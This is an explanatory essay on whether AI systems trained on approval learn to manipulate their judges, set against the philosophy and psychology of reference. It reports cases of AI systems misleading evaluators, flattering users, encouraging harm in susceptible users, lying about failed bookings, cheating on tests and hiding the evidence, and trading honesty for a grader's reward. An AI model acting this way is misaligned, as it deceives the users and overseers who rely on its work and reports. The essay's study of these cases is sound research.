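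Four techniques beat plain training on this task, although the paper's text and summary table differ on how close they came to a probe trained on the correct answers. The techniques did less well on three other datasets. One of these datasets consisted of stories about an AI that must make a certain profit and may forge a bank's website to fool the auditor. Probes trained on the trusted stories tended to rate the fake profits as more genuine than the real ones.

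In the most realistic dataset, the task was to judge whether code that had passed all its tests was correct. None of the techniques performed nearly as well as a probe trained on the correct answers. The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, and the one used for this task was poor even at predicting the test results, so a stronger model might do better.

The technique that worked best on the stories looks for measurements that contradict one another. If the shine suggests a diamond and the hardness doesn't, something has probably interfered with one of the measurements. A probe can learn to recognise interference from these failed attempts to fool the measurements, then look for it in cases where they all agree. The technique needs several measurements and some failed attempts to fool them. One person labelling one picture gives the model only one measurement, so no contradiction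 would appear.

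## Do AI systems trained on human approval learn to influence the people who judge them?

A model can predict its labellers' mistakes without acting on them, but systems trained on human approval do act, and several have won approval for bad work. This can happen in two ways. Training may strengthen whatever behavior people like, so that the system learns to please them without representing them at all. Or the system may represent its judge and try to get a favorable judgement, as it would if it had taken the labelling hypothesis as its goal.

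The difference matters most when the judge changes. A system that has merely learned pleasing habits will keep using them after they stop working on the judge, while one that aims to get a favourable judgement will look for something else that works.

### Turner's objection

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning mostly produces habits and not a desire for reward. Suppose someone trains an AI to put trash in a bin and presses a button each time it succeeds. On Turner's account, each press strengthens whatever processing led up to it, such as recognising a wrapper and reaching for it. The AI was probably attending to the trash at the time, so the press strengthens its pursuit of trash. Textbooks, by contrast, often describe such an AI as trying to get as many presses as possible.

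If the AI later discovers what the button does, it has no motive to take control of it. It may even have a motive to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the AI to care about pressing, and less trash would end up in the bin.

In response to the objection that training favours systems that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it equally favours anything that always accompanies reward. If an AI gets reward only for reaching a target, and the target is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as much as for getting reward. He adds that evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce creatures that aim at this above all else.

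Many goals fit the same labels. This worried Demski, but it reassures Turner because wanting reward is only one of those goals. However, the goals fit equally well only while the judge is right. When a judge approves of bad work, training strengthens whatever produced it, which would put a system that cared only about the task at a disadvantage.

Turner does expect capable systems to care about reward to some extent, though not as their main motive. He also thinks that training on a broad mix of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because they help with every task, whereas thoughts about trash help only with tasks involving trash. He says he hadn't yet tried to analyse training that starts from a pretrained language model, which is how companies now build chatbots.

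His view suggests a test, which is to change a system's beliefs about what the judge likes. If the system aims at the judgement, its behavior should follow the new beliefs. If it has only habits, its behavior should change little until further training changes the habits.

### A hand that seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the best-known early case, in which a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI had developed the training method with researchers at DeepMind.

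Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe how the method works. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward predictor learns to give each moment a score that explains these choices. If the scores in the two clips add up to *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

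*P* = exp(*R*₁) ÷ [exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)].

The robot then learns to behave in ways that the predictor scores highly, while people keep comparing new clips. In the simulated robotics tests, 700 comparisons were enough to train on, and contractors typically spent three to five seconds on each.

The method allows for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. A robot can't exploit random errors, but everyone who watched the hand from that camera angle would tend to make the same mistake. The predictor could therefore learn to give a high score to a hand in front of an object.

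The robot could learn such behavior without knowing that anyone was evaluating it, although OpenAI described it as tricking the evaluators. The method gives the robot observations of its surroundings and a score for what it does, but no model of the person watching. The robot starts by moving at random. Some of those movements presumably looked a little like grasping from the camera's position, so people preferred them and training made them more common, gradually producing what only looks like a deliberate trick.

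The fix also suggests that the robot was not looking for ways to deceive anyone. OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene. The evaluators could then judge depth, so they stopped rewarding the false grasp.

### The chatbot that agreed too much

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

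OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

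OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

User approval had helped train the model, and it also influenced OpenAI's decision to release it. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and went ahead because users had responded well.

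This case involved many real people, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o had an internal model of the people judging it. A general habit of agreeing would earn more thumbs-up from many different people, and that would be enough to explain what OpenAI reported. Memory could in principle let a model adapt to each person. OpenAI saw some cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

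### More approval, but no more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people approved of wrong answers, a figure missing from OpenAI's account. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a language model on a reward that imitates human judgements.

The researchers used two tasks for which they knew the right answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on three rewards. For the reading task, one reward imitated people's evaluations of similar arguments, and another came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbot replies. Because they had too few human evaluations of programs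 to train on, they watched how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program.

They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after this training, without telling them which was which. Readers had three minutes for each question and programmers had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgements.

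| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

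The models' correctness barely rose. Wen and colleagues calculated the acceptance rates in the last column using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in acceptance doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. With the first reward, readers did worse than chance.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The result also wasn't due to a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors after the model was trained. When the researchers instead trained models on whether outputs were truly correct, correctness improved and the remaining wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward, not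 reinforcement learning itself.

The models became more persuasive after training. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the made-up evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted invented statistics as proof. The models' programs also became harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version.

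This result weakens the assumption, used in the earlier calculation in bits, that labellers make mistakes at a constant rate. If training on approval raises the error rate, further labels will contain more mistakes, of a kind the model can already cause.

Nobody had told these models to mislead anyone, but a model can learn to do so without representing the person who judges it. A program written to pass two simple tests will often pass the other simple tests that a person thinks of, whether or not the model represents that person. This explanation is simpler than Wen and colleagues' suggestion that their models may have learned to predict the evaluators' tests, and it fits the results equally well.

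They also tried a probe that had been almost perfect at detecting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own models. One would expect this if the models weren't representing their wrong answers as deceptive, though probes can fail for many other reasons.

The study is limited to two tasks, small models and evaluators who had only a few minutes each. More time or expertise might have reduced the effect. But paid labelling is often rushed too, so the time limits are not a strong reason to dismiss the result.

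### Picking out the people who can be swayed

A model can more easily target its judge if it has information about who is judging. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave models such information in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

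Each type of conversation gave the model a way to earn good ratings through bad behavior. Users seeking therapy wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Users who asked the model to book a ticket couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. Some users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and others hoped to hear that their political views were right.

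The model had already received safety training and at first behaved well in almost all of these conversations. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use and violence, agreeing with extreme political opinions and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, asking, for example, whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

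In the most important experiment, the researchers split the therapy users into two groups. One group had background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and rewarded harmful encouragement. The other seemed independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while advising everyone else appropriately. This also happened when the descriptions didn't say outright that these users were gullible.

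Such a model is hard to catch. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity hardly changed when 2% of users were susceptible, because the tests rarely contained the cues that set off the bad behavior. Two attempted remedies had mixed results:

- Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on the tests.
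- Having another AI remove harmful conversations from training often helped. In the booking task it stopped the lies about successful bookings, and the model learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

This case comes closer than the others to a model representing its judge. The model behaved differently depending on who would rate it, so it must have used some information about that person. But Turner's account can also explain this. Reward could have strengthened one habit for users who seem dependent and another for users who don't, without giving the model a wish for approval. Williams and colleagues compare the behavior to a backdoor, a hidden response that a model gives only to a particular cue.

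They also had a model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning usually justified encouraging harmful behavior as being for the user's own good, even when that meant misreading the situation. It often showed a willingness to manipulate people for their supposed benefit, and in rare cases it openly stated a harmful motive. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so these passages are weak evidence of intention and could equally be another habit that training shaped.

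No real person gave a rating in these experiments, and the researchers chose situations in which manipulation would be rewarded. They argue that the results matter as long as some small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. They also point out that paid labellers are usually safer from this kind of targeting than users are, because the model has no information about the particular person who will judge it and so can learn only tricks that work on labellers in general. A chatbot with access to a user's earlier conversations has much more information it could use to target that user.

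### Models that reason about their graders

Newer models often get much of their reward from automatic graders, such as programs that run tests on their code. They can also reason about how a grader works, which the robot hand could not do.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the test setup, obtained solutions it wasn't meant to see, and then tried to hide what it had done. METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, on that basis, METR estimated the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks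 that take people about 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours.

Extracting a hidden solution shows that a model will pursue the score whether or not it can do the task. Hiding the evidence suggests that the model is also taking into account that someone might look, since there is little reason to hide it otherwise. But hiding the evidence could also be just another habit that was rewarded in training.

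Other incidents raise the same doubt. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks from its production training also began to deceive and sabotage in other settings. This shows that the effects of rewarded cheating can spread well beyond the original tasks, but it doesn't show that the model carried over a representation of the grader. In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that had attacked an outside company during a test seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause when it investigated security incidents involving its own models, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing any of these events to the pursuit of reward alone.

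*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test close to the one Turner's view suggests. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behavior changed too.

Telling a model in a prompt what its grader likes isn't reliable, because the model may treat the statement as a trick. The researchers instead trained the model further on invented news stories, academic papers and textbooks that presented the grader's preferences as established fact. For example, these documents might imply that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and that OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped, then gave both copies the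 same coding tasks.

Let *f* be the use of list comprehensions, G the grader and D the opposing authority, with subscripts showing what each one prefers. The measure is

grader gap = rate of *f* given (G*f*, D*not-f*) − rate of *f* given (G*not-f*, D*f*).

As an invented example, suppose the copy whose grader likes comprehensions writes them 80% of the time and the other copy writes them 30% of the time, a gap of 50 points. A model that ignored both the grader and OpenAI's leadership would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. Because the two versions of the documents swap the preferences but both mention comprehensions, merely reading about comprehensions can't produce a gap.

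The researchers applied this to successive versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved during a training run that aimed to increase capability and included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training. When they compared other pairs of authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed small and changed much less. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to the grader specifically, rather than more obedient in general.

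The same pattern appeared with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then couldn't finish its task without it. In another, it faced a penalty unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The model's honesty depended on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. This effect was small in an early version of the model but much larger late in training.

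To check that the measure worked, the researchers tried it on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward, and this training raised the model's gap on list comprehensions from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed far less in a second model, which Redwood thought had learned cheating less thoroughly. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b already had a gap of 33 points, so this sensitivity isn't limited to unreleased versions of o3 or to models trained to cheat.

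Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. One example comes close to this definition. A user asked a late version of a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. It gave up the task for the reward, though a single answer doesn't show that it would do so reliably.

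Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from Anthropic. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes sampled. The researchers acknowledge that a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

### How much of the objection survives

Turner's objection holds up well in the cases with human judges. Habits can explain the false grasp, the flattery, the persuasive wrong answers and, with some extra complexity, the targeting of simulated users, so none of these systems had to want approval. They still influenced the people who judged them, and in the experiment on reading, habits were enough to make people's judgements worse than chance. Accepting most of Turner's argument therefore doesn't give much reason to worry less about the harm.

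The o3 experiment is much harder to explain this way. A habit of writing loops wouldn't disappear because the model had read that its grader liked something else. But the result fits the exceptions Turner allowed for. A language model has read about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about them. If the model is trained on many kinds of task, working out what the grader wants may be one of the few things that help with all of them.

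But Turner specifically denied that valuing reward for its own sake would become the main motive, and the experiment doesn't show that the model values reward in this way. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only to protect some other aim, such as avoiding changes to itself. Some evidence also supports Turner. Anthropic tested whether rewarding a model for sycophancy could eventually lead it to tamper with its own reward, and Williams and colleagues note that it did so only very rarely, despite a training sequence designed to encourage tampering.

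The best evidence that a model represents its judge and acts on what it believes the judge wants concerns automatic graders. The evidence from real people shows that models learn to win undeserved approval, but not that they do it by representing what those people want. A version of the o3 experiment could test this, using documents about what human labellers like instead of what a grading program rewards. If the model's behavior matched those documents even when the people it was working for wanted something else, drift would no longer be a good explanation.

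## How do people learn what is being pointed at, and could an AI learn it the same way?

A child learning the word "dog" is in much the same position as the AI in the strawberry example. Her parents choose when to say the word, and they sometimes get it wrong, perhaps by calling a distant fox a dog. So "whatever makes my parents say 'dog'" fits what she hears at least as well as "dog" does. But children don't seem to settle on that meaning. A four-year-old may well correct her father about the fox, and if he asks her to find the dog, she won't bring him a convincing picture of one.

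People can tell what is being pointed at, so an AI might be able to learn to do so the same way. To know whether it could, we need to know how children learn it.

### Any act of pointing can be misread

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that a learner can misinterpret any ostensive definition, a definition given by pointing. If you point to two nuts and say "That is called 'two'", the learner may think "two" is the name of those particular nuts. You can say "This number is called 'two'" instead, but that helps only someone who already knows what a number is. Wittgenstein also imagined a person who naturally looks from the fingertip towards the wrist when someone points, so pointing again wouldn't correct them.

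W. V. Quine gave the best-known example in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is visiting people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist would probably write down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "a brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts and a stage of its life, so pointing can't show which meaning is right.

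These alternatives would do no harm in a machine that fetches things, because an AI that wants undetached strawberry parts on the pedestal still has to bring a strawberry. The labelling hypothesis is more dangerous because an AI can satisfy it without bringing one. Quine came close to this problem too. His linguist tests the translation by asking "Gavagai?" in various situations and noting when people agree. Quine stressed that the stimulation of their senses prompts their agreement, not the rabbit, because a good enough counterfeit would produce the same stimulation. User2's button gives the AI the same kind of evidence.

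### Why is a thought about the dog and not its image?

The closest philosophical parallel comes from causal theories of mental content, which try to explain how a thought can be about something. The basic idea is that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. But light from a dog forms an image on the retina, and this image also causes the thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* asks why the thought is about the dog and not the image, or any other step in between.

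One early answer was to count only what causes the thought under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. That rules out foxes seen in fog, but not the retinal image, which also causes the thought in good light.

A more promising answer appeals to biological function. Suppose some rabbits are born with neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. These rabbits survive more often and pass the neurons on. The function of the neurons is then to detect dogs, because it is dogs that affect a rabbit's survival, not images on its retina. Critics reply that neurons that detect anything that looks like a dog would have kept the rabbits alive just as well. Defenders answer that only real dogs eat rabbits. Critics then ask why the neurons shouldn't mean "predator of a certain kind" instead of "dog".

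To give a machine a function of this sort, designers would need a training process in which success depends on the object itself. Evolution needed no record of whether a dog was present, because the dog itself ate the rabbit. But a training process has to record whether there was a strawberry, and it rewards agreement with that record. By the same reasoning, the trained system's function would be to match the record.

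The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that functions could also come from learning. A teacher trains someone to distinguish real dogs from foxes and stuffed toys. On his account, any fox that triggers the thought "dog" after the training has caused a mistake. Jerry Fodor objected that the same fox would have triggered the same thought just before the training ended, so the student may have learned "dog or fox". We can't settle the question by saying that the teacher meant "dog", because a causal theory is supposed to explain meaning without assuming that anyone already means anything.

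AI designers don't have to obey this rule. They can say that the teacher's intention determines the goal. Their difficulty is practical, because the AI has to work out that intention from the examples and whatever else it knows about people.

Fodor's own answer was asymmetric dependence, the theory that a thought is about the cause on which its other causes depend. A fox mistaken for a dog can cause a thought of dogs, but only because dogs cause such thoughts. If you stopped responding to dogs, you would also stop mistaking foxes for them, but you could learn to recognise foxes and still respond to dogs.

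User2's mistakes follow this pattern. She presses the button for a plastic strawberry only because she presses it for real ones. An AI that worked out this dependence could recognise the plastic strawberry as a mistake, which it could not do from the labels alone. To work it out, the AI would need to know how she would respond in situations that never happen.

The theory has more trouble with the steps between the strawberry and the button. If strawberries began to look like lemons, User2 would stop pressing the button for them, but she would still press it for anything with the old appearance. Her response to strawberries therefore depends on her response to their appearance, and not the other way round, so the theory implies that her thought is about the appearance. In reality, she recognises strawberries by several different looks, and by smell and taste, so no single appearance is fundamental.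 But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there may then be nothing fundamental at all, in which case the thought would have no meaning under the theory.

### Is the philosophy any use?

Steiner read this kind of literature hoping to learn how an AI should work out what a person is referring to, and concluded that it hadn't been worth the effort. He complained that philosophers mostly treat reference as a property of sentences. For example, they ask how a sentence about Vanya Ivanova can refer to the right woman when several people have that name. He wanted to know how a listener works out which woman is meant, in enough detail to program.

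Steiner thought that work in the tradition of Paul Grice was more promising. Grice held that a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to affect her listeners through their recognition of that intention. This account fits pointing well, since pointing achieves little unless someone sees that you want them to look. But Steiner found even this work too imprecise to help with AI.

Cappelen and Dever (2021) are more optimistic in *Making AI Intelligible*. They imagine that a neural network called SmartCredit gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550, and she is refused a mortgage because of it. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases to match human assessors' scores. Lucie wants to know what makes 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness. She can't find out by looking inside the network, since the same network could have learned to predict political affiliation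 from different training data. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer in facts outside the network, such as its causal history, and argue that existing theories of this type need adapting because they were designed around humans.

SmartCredit learned from labels, so its score could also mean "what an assessor would have said". If the assessors had consistently underrated people from one town, the network would learn to do the same. Those scores would be errors if the output means creditworthiness, but correct if it means the assessor's opinion. A theory of meaning could settle which description is right, but it wouldn't change anyone's score. Steiner needed a way to build a system that corrects the errors.

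### Three Dalmatians

*Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) gives a more detailed psychological account of the listener. It treats a child learning a word as weighing possible meanings. Each meaning has a prior probability, based on what kinds of meaning words usually have. In this model, the child multiplies that prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing these examples if that meaning were correct.

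Suppose a speaker picks examples at random from everything the word applies to. If the word covers *s* objects, each one has a 1/*s* chance of being picked, so the likelihood of *n* particular examples is

(1/*s*)ⁿ.

According to the size principle, if several meanings fit the examples, the narrowest one makes those examples most likely, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

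In a hypothetical neighbourhood with 100 dogs, ten are Dalmatians. Someone points to a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep". The learner initially thinks a new word is 50 times as likely to mean "dog" as "Dalmatian", because people talk about dogs much more often. The table shows what happens if the next examples are Dalmatians too.

| Dalmatians called "fep" | Likelihood if it means "Dalmatian" | Likelihood if it means "dog" | More probable meaning |
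|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 1/100 | "Dog", by 5 to 1 |
| 2 | 1/100 | 1/10,000 | "Dalmatian", by 2 to 1 |
| 3 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 | "Dalmatian", by 20 to 1 |

When every example is a Dalmatian, "dog" still fits them all, but it becomes an improbable meaning because a random selection of dogs would probably include other breeds.

Xu and Tenenbaum found that people do reason roughly like this. They asked 22 adults to help a puppet called Mr. Frog, who spoke another language, pick out the objects he wanted from photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. After one example, such as a Dalmatian, the adults chose 76% of the available objects of a different type in the same everyday category, such as other breeds of dog. After three examples of the same type, they chose only 16%. When the three examples were of different types, such as a Dalmatian, a terrier and a mutt, they chose 91%.

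Three- and four-year-olds behaved similarly with toys. In one experiment, researchers either named a single toy three times or named three similar toys once each. Both groups heard the word three times, but the children who saw three toys accepted only 6% of the other types in the same everyday category, compared with 40% for those who saw one. The children evidently tracked how many objects had the name, not only how often they heard it.

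A machine that only tracks which features accompany a word would miss this. Three Dalmatians give it no reason to prefer "Dalmatian", because each has all the features of a dog as well. The size principle adds a reason to choose the narrower meaning, but it can also lead to a meaning that is too narrow. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner who began by treating every possible set of objects as equally likely would always choose the set containing only the labelled examples. This is very similar to Demski's version of the wrong goal, in which only the recorded situations count.

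### It matters who picks the examples

The size principle applies only if the speaker picked the examples from the category. If the child picks them and the speaker only says whether each one is a fep, three Dalmatians no longer look like a coincidence, because the child may just like Dalmatians. Any meaning that includes all three predicts three answers of "yes", so the answers don't favor the narrow meaning.

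*Sampling assumptions* describes a follow-up experiment in which learners saw three blue circles called "wugs". In one version a knowledgeable teacher picked all three, and in the other the teacher picked one and a child picked the other two. Although the labelled objects were the same, people were more likely to restrict the word to blue circles when the teacher had picked them all.

The same reasoning could sometimes count against the labelling hypothesis, which says that anything User2 would accept counts. Suppose the shops contain 1,000 real strawberries and 50 wax ones that would fool User2. If User1 picks positive examples at random from the real ones, each example is 1,050 ÷ 1,000 = 1.05 times as likely under the strawberry hypothesis as under the labelling hypothesis. A set of 100 examples is about 130 times as likely.

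But this works only if wax strawberries could have appeared among the examples. If the shops don't sell them, the AI can't learn anything from their absence. The AI must also take into account how User1 picks objects. An AI that only predicts which label each object will get is like the child who picks the objects herself, so it gets no benefit from the size principle.

A learner can infer more by considering how the teacher chooses examples. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) describe a learner who assumes that the teacher picks examples to make her believe the correct hypothesis, which lets her also learn from what the teacher leaves out. If User1 had meant "anything that gets the label", a wax strawberry would have been a very good example to include, because it would have ruled out the more obvious meaning. A teacher who has wax strawberries but never offers one probably doesn't mean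 "anything that gets the label". Some proposed AI systems likewise treat feedback as evidence of what people want.

Assuming that the teacher is this helpful can also mislead the learner. Bonawitz and colleagues found that preschool children explored a toy less after an adult had deliberately shown them one thing it could do, as though they assumed she would have shown them anything else worth finding. An AI could similarly conclude that its teachers had considered and rejected something that had never occurred to them.

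### A meaning missing from the list

Even very young children pay attention to what a speaker has in mind. Xu and Tenenbaum cite research in which an adult looked into a bucket and said "Look, a fep!" while a child was looking at something else. By 18 months, children followed the adult's gaze and took the word to mean the object in the bucket. In another study, an adult announced that she was going to "glip" a doll, did one thing and said "Oops!", then did another and said "There!" Children understood that the second action was glipping.

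These children used what they knew about the speaker to work out what she was talking about. They didn't conclude that "fep" meant whatever adults look at when they say "fep". This is encouraging because it means a learner can understand the labeller without adopting the labelling hypothesis. Understanding the labeller can also help the learner discount the labeller's mistakes, such as the first attempt at glipping.

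Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2009) built a computer model that learns words this way. It assumes that a speaker sees some objects, intends to refer to one or more of them, and chooses words accordingly. The model infers the most likely dictionary from a record of what people said and which objects were present. The speaker's intention is a hidden step between the object and the word, rather like User2's judgement, which comes between the strawberry and the button.

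The model can't learn this step as the meaning, though, because its dictionary can only match words to objects. Xu and Tenenbaum also restricted the meanings their model could learn. They used people's ratings of how similar the objects were to build a tree of categories that runs from Dalmatians to dogs to animals. The tree doesn't include "things that would make the speaker say 'fep'", and the model gives every set of objects outside the tree a prior probability of zero, so it can't learn that meaning.

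These experiments therefore explain how people choose between "Dalmatian" and "dog", but not why they ignore the labelling hypothesis. Children may be born expecting words to refer to things in the world, or learn this early. Either way, the expectation comes from something other than the examples, so designers can't assume that an AI will pick it up from examples alone.

Copying how children learn words would also solve only part of the problem, because understanding a word doesn't make someone want the thing it refers to. A girl may know exactly what "homework" means and still prefer to convince her father that she has done it rather than do it.

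### Does the world supply the categories?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that the world itself narrows the sensible categories to a short list. In a comment exchange with Steiner, he imagined a group of people isolated for so long that they had developed their own language. If they lived among trees, he thought, they would still have a word that matched our "tree".

His main evidence is that babies need few examples to learn a word. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to divide 1,000 objects into members and non-members of a category, and a yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit of information. A learner who considered every division possible would therefore need 1,000 labels. But if she already had 1,000 concepts and only had to find out which one a word referred to, ten well-chosen labels could be enough. Babies learn from far too few examples to be considering every division, so Wentworth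 concludes that they have some way of classifying things before they learn the words.

He also suggested putting two people in separate but identical rooms and asking each to point to whatever a certain word names. If they keep pointing to the same thing, the word probably corresponds to a real pattern in the world.

Steiner doubted that "tree" picks out one definite thing. He asked whether an acorn, a seedling in a plastic bag, or a log without its bark counts as a tree. Other cultures would probably disagree with us about some of these, and one person might answer differently in different contexts. Wentworth replied that a category can be precise even if its boundary is unclear. A statistician might describe a cluster of data exactly, with a mean of 3.55 and a variance of 2.08, without being sure whether a point near the edge belongs to it.

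Steiner's better objection is that there is no uniquely correct way for the AI to match a few examples to one of the many patterns it has found. The result depends on the programming language in which the AI measures simplicity, and on how abstract its designers expect human concepts to be. These choices might not matter with unlimited data, but with only a few examples they can change which pattern the AI picks.

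Wentworth accepted much of this. He didn't expect an arbitrary design to succeed with a realistic amount of data, and he said a key problem was finding one that suits the structure of our universe. But he expected a fairly large class of designs to reach the same categories eventually, since they all learn from the same world. Steiner answered that designers also need a way to tell whether an AI is learning human values well, and that they don't know how to specify one without already referring to human values.

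Their remaining disagreement matters little for strawberries, since an AI that differs from us about unripe ones can still fetch a good strawberry. Human values are a harder case because Wentworth's test requires something to point to. He conceded that values are too abstract for his exact test, but thought there was enough similar evidence that they correspond to a real pattern.

### The pointers problem

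Even if people and AIs find many of the same patterns, they may not represent them in the same way. Wentworth calls the resulting difficulty the pointers problem. The story of the genocide that doesn't show up in the pictures comes from his account. People mostly care about things they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. Statisticians call these latent variables. The pointers problem is to work out what in the world, or in an AI's model of it, corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "corresponds" should mean.

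Some latent variables in a person's model of the world correspond to nothing real. For example, a person may sincerely want ghosts to be happy, but there are no ghosts for an AI to help. If the AI adopts this person's view of the world, it also adopts the mistakes. If it keeps its own, more accurate view, that view may contain nothing that matches what the person wanted. Armstrong's concept extrapolation is meant for cases like this.

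Wentworth is more hopeful that an AI could learn what people mean by a tree. Studying one tree teaches you about others, so an alien or an AI with a very different view of the world would have reason to notice the pattern too.

In the discussion that followed, a commenter suggested that an advanced AI would know what people mean by their words, so they could simply tell it what they wanted. Wentworth answered with the example of an AI trained to maximise how often he presses a button, which he promises to press if the AI designs a fusion power generator. The AI may understand perfectly what he wants and still give him a design with harmful side effects that he won't notice until after pressing the button. Even if an AI understands what people want, its designers would still have to find the intended concept inside it and make that concept its goal.

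### Is "what people label" a natural category too?

Wentworth's argument would be a good answer to the labelling hypothesis if "what people label a strawberry" were an unnatural category, like "all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse". It does seem unnatural if you look only at the objects. They include strawberries, wax fruit, some photographs and perhaps a display of flashing lights, and you can't learn anything about the lights by cutting open the wax fruit.

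But these objects have the same effect on User2. Studying how she reacts to wax fruit helps you predict how she will react to a photograph. Her judgement is therefore a real pattern in the world, and it passes Wentworth's test. Two people who knew her well could independently pick out the same objects as ones she would accept. An AI that works with people has good reason to learn patterns like this.

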